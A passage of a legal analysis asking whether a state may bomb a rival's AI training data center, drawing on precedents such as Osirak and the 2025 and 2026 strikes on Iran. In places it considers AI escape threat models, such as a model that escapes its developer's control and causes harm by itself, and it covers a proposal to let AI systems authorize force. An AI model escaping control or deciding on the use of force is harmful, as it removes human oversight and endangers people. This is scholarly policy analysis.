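State A would have to consider talks, inspections, export controls and protective measures at home. If it could secure its own power grid and military networks against an AI-assisted cyberattack, it could not easily claim that bombing was necessary. Force must also be capable of stopping the attack, so a strike that leaves the dangerous capability intact cannot be necessary.

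Proportionality limits how much force a state may use. Lawyers measure it either against the attack the state has suffered or against what it takes to end the danger. In *Oil Platforms*, the court found that an American operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels was disproportionate to the attack that prompted it. A mine of unknown origin had damaged one American warship without killing anyone. When the attack has not happened yet, the force can be compared only with a forecast. State A would have to show that it used no more force than was needed to stop the predicted attack, so exaggerating the prediction would let it justify more force than the danger required.

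In the running example, a missile strike fails the test if malware would halt the training run as reliably. If only missiles would work, State A would still have to justify the loss of the hospital network's computers. It would also have to consider how long the effect would last, because State B could rebuild in a year or two. State A would then have to strike again or explain why a delay justified a war.

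### State B's model at four stages

State A's legal position changes as State B's program develops. The table assumes that State A has tried peaceful means.

| Stage | What the "armed attack" would be | If an attack must have begun | If it must be imminent | If the last chance is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Some use of a model that does not exist | No right to strike | No right to strike | No right, except on the widest reading of the 2002 strategy |
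| Training run | Later military use, or harm by a model that escapes control | No right to strike | No right to strike | Only if a capability still in the making counts |
| Finished model | An attack that State B could mount but has not planned | No right to strike | No right to strike | Arguable if there is good evidence of intent |
| Preparations to attack | A particular operation against State A | Only once State B is irrevocably committed | Yes, if force is necessary and proportionate | Yes, on the same conditions |

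During construction, State A cannot say what the armed attack would be. The chips may not have arrived, and the company may not have decided what to train. Nobody in State B intends an attack, and State A cannot point to capability instead, because State B does not have it yet. The facts match Deeks's example of a general worry about what may happen someday.

The training run poses the two dangers that proponents of MAIM describe. One is that State B will use the model to dominate its rivals. Outcompeting their companies would not be an armed attack, since even deliberate economic coercion is not force under the Charter. State B could instead use new weapons, but that attack depends on decisions its leaders have not yet made. They hope to use the model in their armed forces, but this does not amount to a plan to attack a particular country, since every government that funds military research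 hopes for better weapons.

The other danger is that the model escapes control and does the damage itself, without anyone intending an attack. Some lawyers think an armed attack need not be intended, because its definition depends only on scale and effects. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice suggested that intent does matter when it asked whether Iran had aimed specifically at American ships. State A would also have to say whose attack it was. A commercial model is not an organ of State B, and states still dispute whether the right of self-defense applies to attacks for which no state is responsible.

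The Caroline case matches this danger more closely than it first appears. Britain complained that the American government had failed to restrain private people, and Waxman quotes a British official in 1838 who called the American authorities "either unable or unwilling" to prevent aggression against Canada. State A could say the same of a government that cannot control the model its own company is training. But the rebels on Navy Island were already firing guns, while State A would be predicting that a system still in training will one day escape, that it will cause harm on the scale of an armed attack, and that State A will be among the victims.

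Once the model is finished, State B may be able to do grave harm, for instance by finding flaws in the software that runs State A's power grid, but possessing the model is not an attack. Even Greenwood, who favors a flexible view of imminence, asks for evidence that an opponent both has the weapons and intends to use them. If State B has threatened State A or attacked it before, its capability can strengthen the evidence of intent. Capability is a poor substitute for that evidence, especially with AI, because a model has more uses than a missile silo. The model that finds flaws in a foreign power grid can also find them in State B's own grid and schedule surgeries in its hospitals.

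A strike is also much less useful at this stage. A finished model is a file of weights, which State B can copy to other data centers long before State A's missiles arrive. Destroying the original data center would then reduce State B's computing power but leave it with the model. A strike might still slow State B down, but State A would have to show that the delay would prevent an attack.

In the last stage, suppose State B's armed forces install the model on their own servers, use it to plant malware in State A's power grid, and receive an order to black out the country on a given date. State A can now identify the attack and the people who intend it. The imminence reading permits force if the blackout would be grave enough to count as an armed attack and State A cannot prevent it by removing the malware or disconnecting the affected systems. State A would have to direct that force at whatever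 State B needs for the operation. That may be the military servers, in which case the original data center outside the city is no longer a necessary target.

The strict reading is harder to apply to cyberattacks. Deeks asks when a cyberattack begins if the attacker plants a "logic bomb", malicious code that lies dormant until a set moment. One could argue that the attack occurs when the code enters the system, or only when it causes a blackout. If Dinstein's test is right, State A could act once State B had passed the point of no return, but State B may never visibly pass that point if it can cancel its operation with one command.

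### The closing window

State A may never see that final stage. An army has to move tanks and fuel, but a cyberattack can reach its target in less than a second and, as Deeks notes, rarely has a build-up phase to warn the victim. The case for acting earlier is strongest for such attacks. Thomas Oakley, a retired US Army lawyer, makes a general version of that case in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026). He argues that lawyers have misread Webster, and that the Caroline standard requires necessity, of which imminence is only one sign. On his account, a threat can become impossible to stop well before it becomes imminent, because an opponent may be working towards "strategic immunity", the point at which military action against it would bring unacceptable losses.

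Oakley's argument applies well to AI, though he does not discuss it. Until training ends, the program depends on one large installation, and covert sabotage might stop it. Afterwards the weights can be anywhere, and the model may help State B defend its networks, design weapons and find targets. If State A waits until an attack is imminent, it may have only minutes to respond, or no means of responding. Destroying a few chips this year could make a later war unnecessary, so the early attack might also be more proportionate. On this view, a rule that forbids early attack requires State A to wait for an attack it will not be able to stop. Schmitt has warned that states at risk will ignore such a rule.

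Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, go further and propose letting AI systems authorize force against threats that are not imminent. The usual objection is that force used today against a danger expected in 2029 can hardly be a last resort. They reply that an AI able to calculate every intervening move, as a chess engine does, could apply the necessity test as if it were already 2029. They acknowledge that this conclusion is controversial. A government planning a strike lacks the complete information a chess engine has about the board and the rules, and has to guess what its rival's leaders will decide.

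The closing-window argument shows that State A is losing its chance to act, but not that State B will attack. Oakley's test first requires an opponent that has threatened or committed an armed attack, or something equivalent, and he has in mind a record of proxy warfare and direct strikes. State B has no such record. Without that requirement, the test would let any state attack any rival that was about to become too strong to attack.

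If State A also runs a frontier program, State B can use the same argument to claim that State A's next training run is State B's last chance to act. Michael Doyle, an American scholar who supports some early uses of force, warned that unless states agree on what counts as a threat, "every state will be preempting every other state's preventive strikes". The danger is greater under MAIM because states would prepare their sabotage in advance and tell one another that they had done so.

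State B would have the better legal claim. State A fears a remote danger, which is what a model may someday do. If State A moves missiles into position and orders an attack on the data center, State B faces an armed attack whose timing, target and source are known. On the imminence reading, State B may then lawfully strike those missiles first if nothing else would stop them.

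## How have states reacted to strikes on nuclear facilities?

In 1981, long before the dispute over AI, Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq and claimed that a state must strike before its last chance to do so disappears. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007 and attacked Iran with the United States in both 2025 and 2026. No international court has ruled on whether any of these attacks was legal, so their effect on the law depends on how the attackers justified them and whether other governments accepted the justification.

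### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to start up. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died. Israel told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defense because Iraq intended to use the reactor to make atomic bombs. It added that once the reactor was running, bombing it would spread radioactive material over Baghdad, so this had been the last safe moment to act.

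All fifteen members of the Council voted for Resolution 487, which condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter. The Council also affirmed the right of Iraq and every other state to pursue "technological and nuclear development" for peaceful purposes, and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It imposed no sanctions, because American diplomats had kept them out of the text.

American officials gave different reasons for condemning their ally Israel. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) quotes one statement of the American view, that nothing showed Iraq was planning an attack and that the "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" does not by itself justify force. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, made a narrower argument to the Council, saying that Israel had violated the Charter solely because it had not exhausted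 peaceful means. This implies that a government that had tried diplomacy for longer might have had a case. Britain's ambassador used the language of the Caroline standard, saying he saw no instant or overwhelming necessity.

Iraq belonged to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In its resolution, the Council cited the agency's report that inspections in Iraq had been satisfactory so far. The Council also called on Israel, which has never joined the treaty, to open its own facilities to inspection.

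Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, had never signed an armistice and still considered itself at war. The Security Council nevertheless condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which counts against the argument that an old, unfinished conflict removes the need for a new justification for using force.

Opinion of the raid softened after 1991, when inspectors discovered how far Iraq's secret weapons program had gone, but the Security Council never revised its condemnation. Much of the program dated from after 1981, however, and historians still argue about whether the bombing delayed Iraq or made it try harder.

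### Al Kibar, 2007

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria. Israel did not admit to the strike until 2018. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace, denied building a reactor, and cleared the site. In 2008 the United States published intelligence that the building had housed a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor, which Syria, as a party to the NPT, should have declared.

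Israel sent the Security Council no Article 51 letter after the Al Kibar strike, so other governments had no legal claim to accept or reject. The Council took no action and few governments protested. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law in Amsterdam, attributes the lack of outcry to secrecy on both sides. He concludes that Osirak and Al Kibar do not point to a new right to use force against the spread of nuclear weapons. Israel did not claim such a right on either occasion, and states have not generally accepted one since.

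Gill suggests that the strike on Al Kibar may have been unlawful but excusable. He groups it with the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999. In his view, a negotiated settlement was virtually impossible in all three cases, and the attacker used no more force than the emergency required. Under those conditions, other governments may tolerate an attack without accepting that it was lawful.

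### Iran, June 2025

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. In the spring of 2025 it was negotiating with the United States over its enrichment of uranium, a process that yields reactor fuel or, if taken further, material for a bomb. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran could make enough weapon-usable uranium for a bomb within days, but that it had not decided to build one and would need at least a year to fit a warhead to a missile. On June 12, as the Stockholm research institute SIPRI notes, the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its inspection agreement.

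Israel attacked the next day. Its aircraft and drones struck nuclear sites, missile forces and air defenses, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities. On June 22 the United States bombed the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran responded by attacking an American base in Qatar after giving warning. A ceasefire followed on June 24.

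Israel justified the operation in a letter to the Security Council on June 17. It said it faced the threat of imminent Iranian attacks and called the operation the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. It also described the operation as part of an "ongoing armed conflict", citing the missiles Iran had fired at Israel in 2024. The United States claimed collective self-defense in its own letter on June 27. Collective self-defense means helping another state that is entitled to defend itself, so the American case depended mainly on Israel's.

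Israel's claim that an attack was imminent persuaded few lawyers. Gill points out that experts disagreed about whether Iran was close to having a weapon, that there was no open sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack, and that talks were still under way. Michael Schmitt, however, was open to treating Israel's operation as lawful anticipatory self-defense, according to law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026).

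Cohen and Shany offered a different defense of Israel within days of the attack, in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025). They agreed that international law allows no preventive self-defense against a weapons program and that the Council had treated Osirak accordingly. But they argued that Israel and Iran were already at war. Iran had surrounded Israel with allied armed groups, several of which had been attacking it since October 2023. Iran had also fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in April and October 2024, and its leaders kept threatening to do so again. If all this was one conflict in which Israel was defending itself, Israel did not need a new armed attack to justify each strike.

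This argument is stronger than the claim of imminence because it relies on attacks that had already happened. Cohen and Shany limit it by applying necessity and proportionality throughout the war, rejecting Yoram Dinstein's view that these conditions govern only the first decision to fight. In their view, a state already defending itself may act sooner against a growing danger than a state at peace, because an army at war doesn't have to wait for its enemy to escalate first. *The Primacy of Jus in Bello in an Ongoing Armed Conflict* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) contains a bolder version of the argument, in which lawyers should judge the operation mainly by the law of armed conflict.

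Critics reply that this confuses the law of armed conflict with the rules on whether a state may use force at all. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Xu, 2025) quotes Schmitt, who accepts a continuing right of self-defense while hostilities are "relatively uninterrupted". But when a state turns to nuclear targets after a "relative lull", Schmitt thinks it appropriate to ask again whether it has a basis for using force. Iran's last direct attack on Israel came more than eight months before the strikes.

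Marko Milanovic, another international lawyer, objected that Israel's leaders had described their purpose as stopping a future nuclear attack, so he saw no reason to judge their actions as a response to some other, ongoing attack. He also doubted that occasional rockets from Hezbollah or the Houthis could make it proportionate to bomb nuclear plants and kill a country's military leadership. Cohen and Shany accept that proportionality is the harder question for Israel. Their answer depends partly on Israeli intelligence that Iran was about to assemble a bomb.

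The strikes also made Iran's program harder to monitor. By September 2025, Xu reports, inspectors could no longer account for about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, because Iran had kept them out of key sites since the attacks. According to early American assessments, the bombing had probably delayed Iran's program by months. Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile begun to restore UN sanctions, a peaceful measure that was already available to them when the strikes took place in June.

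### Iran, 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The United States aimed to destroy Iran's missiles, missile factories, navy and other security infrastructure, and to ensure that Iran never had nuclear weapons. These aims were far broader than those of a raid on a reactor, so the war is a poor precedent for one. Iran retaliated against Israel and against Arab states that host American bases.

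American officials justified the attack in several ways. United Nations ambassador Mike Waltz described 47 years of Iranian hostility as a series of armed attacks. President Trump said the Iranians "were going to attack first". Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggested that Iran would have retaliated against American forces if Israel had attacked alone, but later backed away from this. *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC* (McBrien, 2026) quotes the formal letter of March 10, in which the United States said it was acting both in its own self-defense and in the collective self-defense of Israel. It accused Iran of waging a "religious war of annihilation" and of hiding behind armed groups such as Hamas and the Houthis.

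The fullest American argument came on April 21 in a memorandum by Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, reprinted as Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). Rubinstein argues, without relying on imminence, that Iran started an armed conflict through years of direct and indirect attacks, that the conflict was under way by June 2025 at the latest, and that it never ended. He takes his test for when a conflict ends from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which looks for a general close of military operations, stable enough that a resumption is unlikely. A ceasefire during which both sides planned for more fighting does not meet that test. He concludes that the United States did not have to show again that an attack was imminent, or that its force was necessary and proportionate.

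*On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, a critique published by Just Security, first cites the administration's own statements that the war was over. Trump announced its "Official END" in June 2025, and that October the State Department listed it among eight wars he had ended. The critique then argues that the ICRC test for an armed conflict does not settle whether a state has the right to use force. The test is meant to keep the Geneva Conventions in force for as long as people need their protection. Its threshold is very low, and capturing a single soldier can be enough to meet it. If meeting it also settled the right to use force, one prisoner could justify a full-scale war. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but this did not make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful.

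Rubinstein relies mainly on a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, one of his predecessors, who said that a state lawfully fighting an armed group need not reassess imminence before every action against it. Rubinstein extends this from armed groups to states, and from imminence to necessity and proportionality. But the Just Security critique points out that the American government's own 2016 framework kept both conditions in force during an ongoing conflict when other states' rights were at stake.

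Even if the theory is sound, it applies only if the conflict began with an armed attack by Iran. Rubinstein lists many candidates, including the 1983 bombing of the US Marines in Lebanon, well over 100 attacks on American personnel and facilities in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024, and Iran's missile attacks on Israel. Some of these were grave, but it is hard to show that Iran was legally responsible for what the armed groups did, since under the Nicaragua judgment arming them is not enough. Iran itself launched the two missile attacks of 2024, but each followed Israeli strikes on Iranian officials or Iran's allies. Rubinstein lists no Iranian attack on the United States or Israel between the ceasefire of June 2025 and the new war.

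The claim that diplomacy had failed was also hard to support. Omani mediators expected technical talks to continue the following week, and Rubio had recently said that Iran was "not enriching right now". Rubinstein replies, correctly, that a state does not lose its right of self-defense by negotiating in good faith, but this does not show that Iran's attacks had given the United States that right.

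Some of the lawyers most sympathetic to Israel in 2025 judged the new war less favorably. Schmitt, writing with Tess Bridgeman and Ryan Goodman shortly before it began, found no basis for an attack. Shany and Cohen concluded that the ceasefires and the damage already done to Iran's nuclear program had made the case for force harder to sustain. These lawyers accept that some facts could justify an early strike, so their objections carry more weight than those of lawyers who reject all anticipatory force. More than 100 international law experts also signed a letter, reposted by CPNN as *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn*, that called the strikes a clear violation of the Charter.

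### Who condemned the attacks on Iran

The Security Council adopted no resolution condemning the 2025 or 2026 attack on Iran, and the United States could have vetoed one. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it had no veto, and the United States, its most powerful ally, voted to condemn the attack. The Council's inaction in 2025 and 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what its members thought the law was. The statements of individual governments are better evidence.

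Nobody keeps an official tally of these statements. The table counts governments whose positions lawyers and journalists singled out, excluding Iran, Israel and the United States. France and Germany appear twice under 2025 because they took different positions on Israel's attack and the American one.

| Reaction | June 2025 | From February 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Condemned the attack or disputed its legality | 10: Algeria, China, Egypt, Iraq, Japan, Pakistan, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Sierra Leone, United Arab Emirates | 6: Belgium, China, France, Italy, Russia, Spain |
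| Supported the attack or the attacker's right of self-defense | 2: France and Germany, on Israel's attack | 4: Albania, Australia, Canada, Ukraine |
| Avoided the legal question | 3: Britain; France and Germany, on the American attack | 5: Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand |
| Groups of states that condemned the attack | Organization of Islamic Cooperation (57 members), BRICS (11) | African Union (55), which also condemned Iran's retaliation |

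If each member of these groups counts as a separate critic, roughly sixty states objected in each year, or nearly a third of the UN's membership. In 2025, the Organization of Islamic Cooperation called Israel's attack a "flagrant violation" of the Charter, according to a scholars' petition on the German blog Völkerrechtsblog. Group statements can hide differences, however. Albania belongs to that organization but supported the war of 2026. Saudi Arabia condemned Israel's strikes in June 2025 but, according to Chaldean News' *Reaction to Iran Strikes*, expressed only "deep concern" about the American ones.

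Hardly any of the states that supported the strikes called them lawful. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) quotes nearly identical 2026 statements from Canada and Australia, which backed the United States in acting to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon but did not mention self-defense. Belgium's foreign minister said that the operation did not comply with the norms but was "justified for global security". His Dutch counterpart said that international law "isn't the only framework", and Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany said that it was not the time to lecture allies.

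Britain was especially careful. In June 2025 it said that the United States had acted to "alleviate" a threat and that British forces had not taken part. In 2026 it at first restricted military cooperation with the United States. On March 1 it published a summary of its legal position, which Just Security reports was based on defending itself and regional allies against Iranian missiles and drones. If Britain had thought the original attack lawful, it could have said so and joined it on that basis.

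UN Secretary-General António Guterres condemned both the American and Israeli strikes and Iran's attacks on its neighbors, according to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026). Most Security Council members did not condemn both. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, an advocacy organization, complained that few of them condemned the first strikes the way they condemned Iran's retaliation.

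Shany and Cohen compare the mild Western response to the idea, familiar from Kosovo, that an attack can be illegal but legitimate. Iran's government had lost sympathy by killing thousands of protesters in January 2026, and it lost more by attacking neighboring states. Shany and Cohen also note that some states that condemned this war had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so a condemnation may reflect politics as much as law.

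Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply to them, offers the less flattering explanation that Western governments were either afraid of Trump or hoped the war would succeed. It also notes that the United States and Israel never asked the Security Council or the General Assembly for support, as governments with a claim to legitimacy might have done.

### What silence can change

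Amending the UN Charter requires the support of two thirds of its members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. States can also change how the Charter is interpreted without amending it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the way states apply a treaty affects its interpretation if their practice shows that the parties agree on what it means. The Charter has 193 parties, and dozens of them have called the attacks on Iran unlawful, so there is no agreement that it permits such attacks.

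Custom changes more easily, because it does not need every state's consent. A state may break a rule and claim a new right, and other states may come to accept the claim over time. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a state's failure to react may show that it accepts a practice as law, but only if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for it.

Al Kibar fails that test because Israel claimed no legal right to strike, and for months other governments did not know for certain what it had destroyed. The attacks on Iran come closer to meeting it, because the attacks were public and the attackers had sent letters to the Council. But many governments had non-legal reasons to stay silent. European states depended on American protection against Russia, and Trump had threatened to punish Spain for its legal stance. Gill adds that even open expressions of "understanding"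 are not evidence that a state believes an act is lawful.

The attackers' own arguments also limit how far their strikes can change the law. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that a state which breaks a rule but defends its conduct by appealing to an exception to that rule confirms the rule. The United States made such an appeal in 2025 and 2026 when it invoked self-defense and insisted that Iran had attacked first. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* adds that a new customary rule must be open to every state, and that neither attacking government had described a right that it would let its enemies use.

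Six weeks later Rubinstein came closer to claiming one. In a footnote to his memorandum, he argues that the last effective opportunity to defend a population from nuclear attack by Iran or another "rogue regime" would come before that regime had a nuclear weapon. This is hard to reconcile with what the United States said about military capacity in 1981. It is also an open statement of legal opinion by a powerful government, and a new rule might begin that way. But Rubinstein does not base his legal case for the war on this argument, and he limits it to "rogue" governments without saying who decides which governments qualify.

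If the ban on force is a peremptory norm, it is even harder to change, because only a later norm of the same rank can modify it. Gill says this would require acceptance by all states or an overwhelming majority, a possibility he dismisses as too unlikely. Silence may still make the ban less effective in practice, since a government that expects no protest has less to lose by breaking it.

### From reactors to data centers

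The principle in the American statement of 1981 applies to AI. State B's data center may give it the capacity to injure State A, but capacity alone did not justify the attack on Osirak, and most lawyers thought it did not justify the attacks on Iran either. State A might argue that it has to bomb before State B copies its finished model to other sites. Israel made a similar argument in 1981, when it told the Council that it had to bomb before the reactor started up, and the Council condemned Israel anyway. The Council's resolution affirmed a right to peaceful "technological" as well as nuclear development, and training a model for companies and hospitals fits those words.

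The theory of a continuing armed conflict does not help State A at the start, because the two states are at peace, but it could become useful under MAIM. Suppose State A wrecks some of State B's chips with malware and State B does the same in return. State A might then claim that a conflict had begun and that it could fire missiles without showing that a new attack was imminent. Rubinstein argues that even limited attacks may justify an operation large enough to end a conflict decisively. On the critics' view, State A would still have to show that it was the victim of an armed attack and had not started the exchange.

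Many governments tolerated the use of force against Iran in 2026, but they would probably not tolerate an attack on a leading AI power. Iran had few friends, had just killed thousands of its own citizens and had threatened for decades to destroy Israel. China and the United States trade with almost every country, and either could call the Security Council into session within hours. Third states would also have more to lose directly, because their companies and public services may run on the data center that State A destroys.

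The greatest difference is that Iraq, Syria and Iran had all promised not to build nuclear weapons and had agreed to inspections. The NPT gave other governments a definition of the forbidden activity, an agency to look for it, and a procedure for reporting a breach to the Security Council. Inspectors could measure how much uranium a country had and how enriched it was. When the IAEA's board found against Iran on June 12, 2025, Israel and the United States could at least say that Iran had broken an international obligation. But a breach did not give them a right to use force, because the NPT does not authorize force and Article 51 requires an armed attack.

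No comparable treaty limits how capable an AI system may be. State B therefore breaks no promise by training its model, and no agency can certify that it has gone too far. This makes State A's legal position weaker than that of the governments that bombed Iran. The absence of a treaty might help State A argue that it had no inspectors or sanctions procedure to turn to before using force. But it would first have to show that it had tried to negotiate limits and inspections, presumably ones that covered its own program too.

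## Does a threat to a nation's survival widen the right to use force?

Suppose State A's lawyers tell its leaders that Article 51 gives them no right to bomb State B's data center because no attack is imminent. The leaders may answer that their country's existence is at stake, and that no rule can oblige a nation to wait for its own destruction. The best-known legal support for this answer is a passage in a 1996 advisory opinion.

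### The survival passage

The UN General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice (1996) replied that using them would generally break the law of armed conflict. But it could not decide whether their use would be unlawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which "the very survival of a ..." was at stake. According to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the president's casting vote carried it. Some dissenters thought the court had been too lenient towards nuclear weapons, while others thought it had a duty to decide.

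In this passage the judges were discussing which weapons a state may use once it has a right to defend itself, although read alone it seems to free a state in mortal danger from the ordinary rules. They had already addressed the right itself, holding that necessity, proportionality and the duty to report to the Security Council apply whatever the weapon. They also held unanimously that a threat or use of nuclear force is unlawful if it breaches Article 2(4) and "fails to meet all the requirements of Article 51". That finding contains no exception for survival.

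The judges' doubt came from the law of armed conflict. They found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the rules that protect civilians, but were not certain that every possible use would break those rules. When they then mentioned each state's right to survival, they tied it to self-defense under Article 51.

*Dissenting opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996) treats survival as a restriction. Shahabuddeen wrote that if nuclear weapons are lawful at all, necessity and proportionality suggest that a state may use them only when its survival is at stake. Carl-August Fleischhauer, who voted for the passage, likewise described their use as a last resort for a state that was already the victim of an attack.

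Another part of the opinion weakens State A's case. The International Court of Justice wrote that nuclear weapons could "destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet". Few warnings about superintelligence describe anything worse, yet the judges kept the ordinary conditions of self-defense. They were not asked whether one state may bomb another's arsenal, so they did not rule on it. Still, the opinion does not support the idea that a large enough danger removes the requirement of an armed attack for self-defense.

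### The return of self-preservation

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Shany and Cohen suggested in Just Security that some states may be reviving an old right of self-preservation without saying so. Nineteenth-century governments used this right to justify preventive strikes, intervention in neighboring countries and even the suppression of unrest that might spread across a border. On the conventional view, the Caroline standard limited the right, and the UN Charter then replaced it and made the Security Council responsible for keeping states safe.

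The argument for reviving a state's natural right to exist starts from the Security Council's failure to protect states. The Council did not remove the danger that Iran posed to Israel, and Shany and Cohen doubt that deterrence would have reassured Israel either, given the ideology of Iran's leaders. Most lawyers still insisted that Israel could act only once an attack was imminent or under way. On this argument, if no institution protects a state and the law forbids it to protect itself in time, its natural right to exist must apply. Shany and Cohen find possible traces of such a right in the 1996 passage, in American practice after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in Article 51's description of self-defense as "inherent".

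They do not recommend reviving the right. They call the development "highly problematic" because any state could abuse it, and would prefer that institutions deal with threats before they become existential.

The legal evidence for the right is also thin. The 1996 passage is about weapons. The word "inherent" is weak evidence because the same opinion also describes some of the limits on self-defense as inherent in the concept. Russia threatened Ukraine's existence in 2022, an example Shany and Cohen themselves mention, and the ordinary law of self-defense clearly covered Ukraine's response. A separate right of self-preservation would therefore matter mainly when nobody has attacked and no attack is imminent, which is when a government's claim that its survival is threatened is hardest to check.

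Germany's past claims of necessity are another reason for caution. In August 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted that invading Belgium broke international law, but said that "necessity knows no law". After the Second World War, the defense at Nuremberg argued that Germany alone could decide whether it had needed to invade Norway to protect itself. The tribunal rejected this because international law would be unenforceable if nobody else could review such a claim.

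Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether the United States was still trying to justify its actions legally in 2026. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* (2026) accuses the Trump administration of dropping the pretense of compliance, whereas earlier governments had at least defended their contested doctrines as interpretations of the law. Shany and Cohen reply in effect that both attackers used the traditional language of self-defense. The American letter to the Security Council and Rubinstein's memorandum support them on this point. Both documents rely on alleged Iranian attacks, so neither is good evidence of a right of self-preservation.

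Even if the right existed, it would be hard to extend it from Iran to State B. Shany and Cohen's argument relies on Iran's government having openly sought another country's destruction, and they know of no modern parallel. State B has only backed a company that is training a model.

### The fear that a rival will dominate

The two dangers behind MAIM, domination by a rival and loss of control, raise different legal problems. In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) write that being first to superintelligence is now seen as a matter of survival, and that Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint would help the other. They think calling the competition a race may make the danger worse. "Survival" is also used more loosely here, because a country that falls into second place still has its territory, people and government.

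Lawyers disagreed long before the Charter about whether fear of a rising neighbor justified war. Alberico Gentili accepted it as a ground in the sixteenth century, and Hugo Grotius rejected it in 1625. Emer de Vattel, the Swiss jurist whom Shany and Cohen associate with self-preservation, argued in 1758 that growing power alone gave no right to attack, but that it might when combined with proof of injustice or ambition. So even under the older and far more permissive law, State A would have needed evidence of State B's behavior as well as its capabilities.

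Since 1945, international law has not treated a shift in the balance of power as an armed attack. When the Soviet Union's first nuclear test ended the American monopoly in 1949, no government claimed that the test itself triggered a right of self-defense. The American Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983, a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, is a closer parallel. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first from behind such a shield, making their own deterrent worthless. They protested, invoked a 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses, and negotiated, but they did not claim a right to bomb American laboratories.

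The strongest version of the domination argument is similar. State B's AI might one day locate State A's submarines or disable its missiles, leaving State A unable to deter an attack. Losing a deterrent is far more serious than losing a market, and State A might never regain its deterrent. But nobody would have attacked State A at that point. If State B then demanded territory and threatened to take it by force, the threat would breach Article 2(4) and could help to show that an attack was imminent.

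### The fear that nobody will be in control

The other danger is that a superintelligent system will escape everyone's control. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) argues for an international ban because such systems would be agents with their own objectives, whereas the international security system assumes that people control the most dangerous weapons. Future of Citizenship's *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* (2026) asks how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. Much of the answer depends on who the attacker would be.

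Article 51 does not say who must commit the armed attack. In a 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, the International Court of Justice referred to an attack by one state against another, wording that several judges thought too narrow. The Security Council had mentioned self-defense in its resolutions after al-Qaeda's September 11 attacks. But al-Qaeda is an organization of people with a purpose. An AI system has no legal personality, and a model's escape from State B's data center might look more like an industrial accident than an armed attack.

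States have not treated accidents as armed attacks, even when radiation crossed a border. Fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear plant spread across Europe in 1986. In 1978, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada billed the Soviet Union for the cleanup and eventually received three million Canadian dollars.

State A might reply that only the harm matters, not the intention behind it. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) reads the Nicaragua judgment this way, but the judgment is less clear. The judges said it was difficult to decide whether some incursions from Nicaragua into its neighbors were armed attacks because they knew so little about the possible motives. And even if intention is irrelevant, scale and effects show only how grave an attack is, so State A would still have to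 explain why it may bomb State B.

### When is a company's AI the state's responsibility?

The simplest explanation would attribute the AI's conduct to State B. Attribution would be fairly easy if State B's army were running the model. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The same rule would arguably cover a military system that attacked State A against orders, because the army chose to deploy it.

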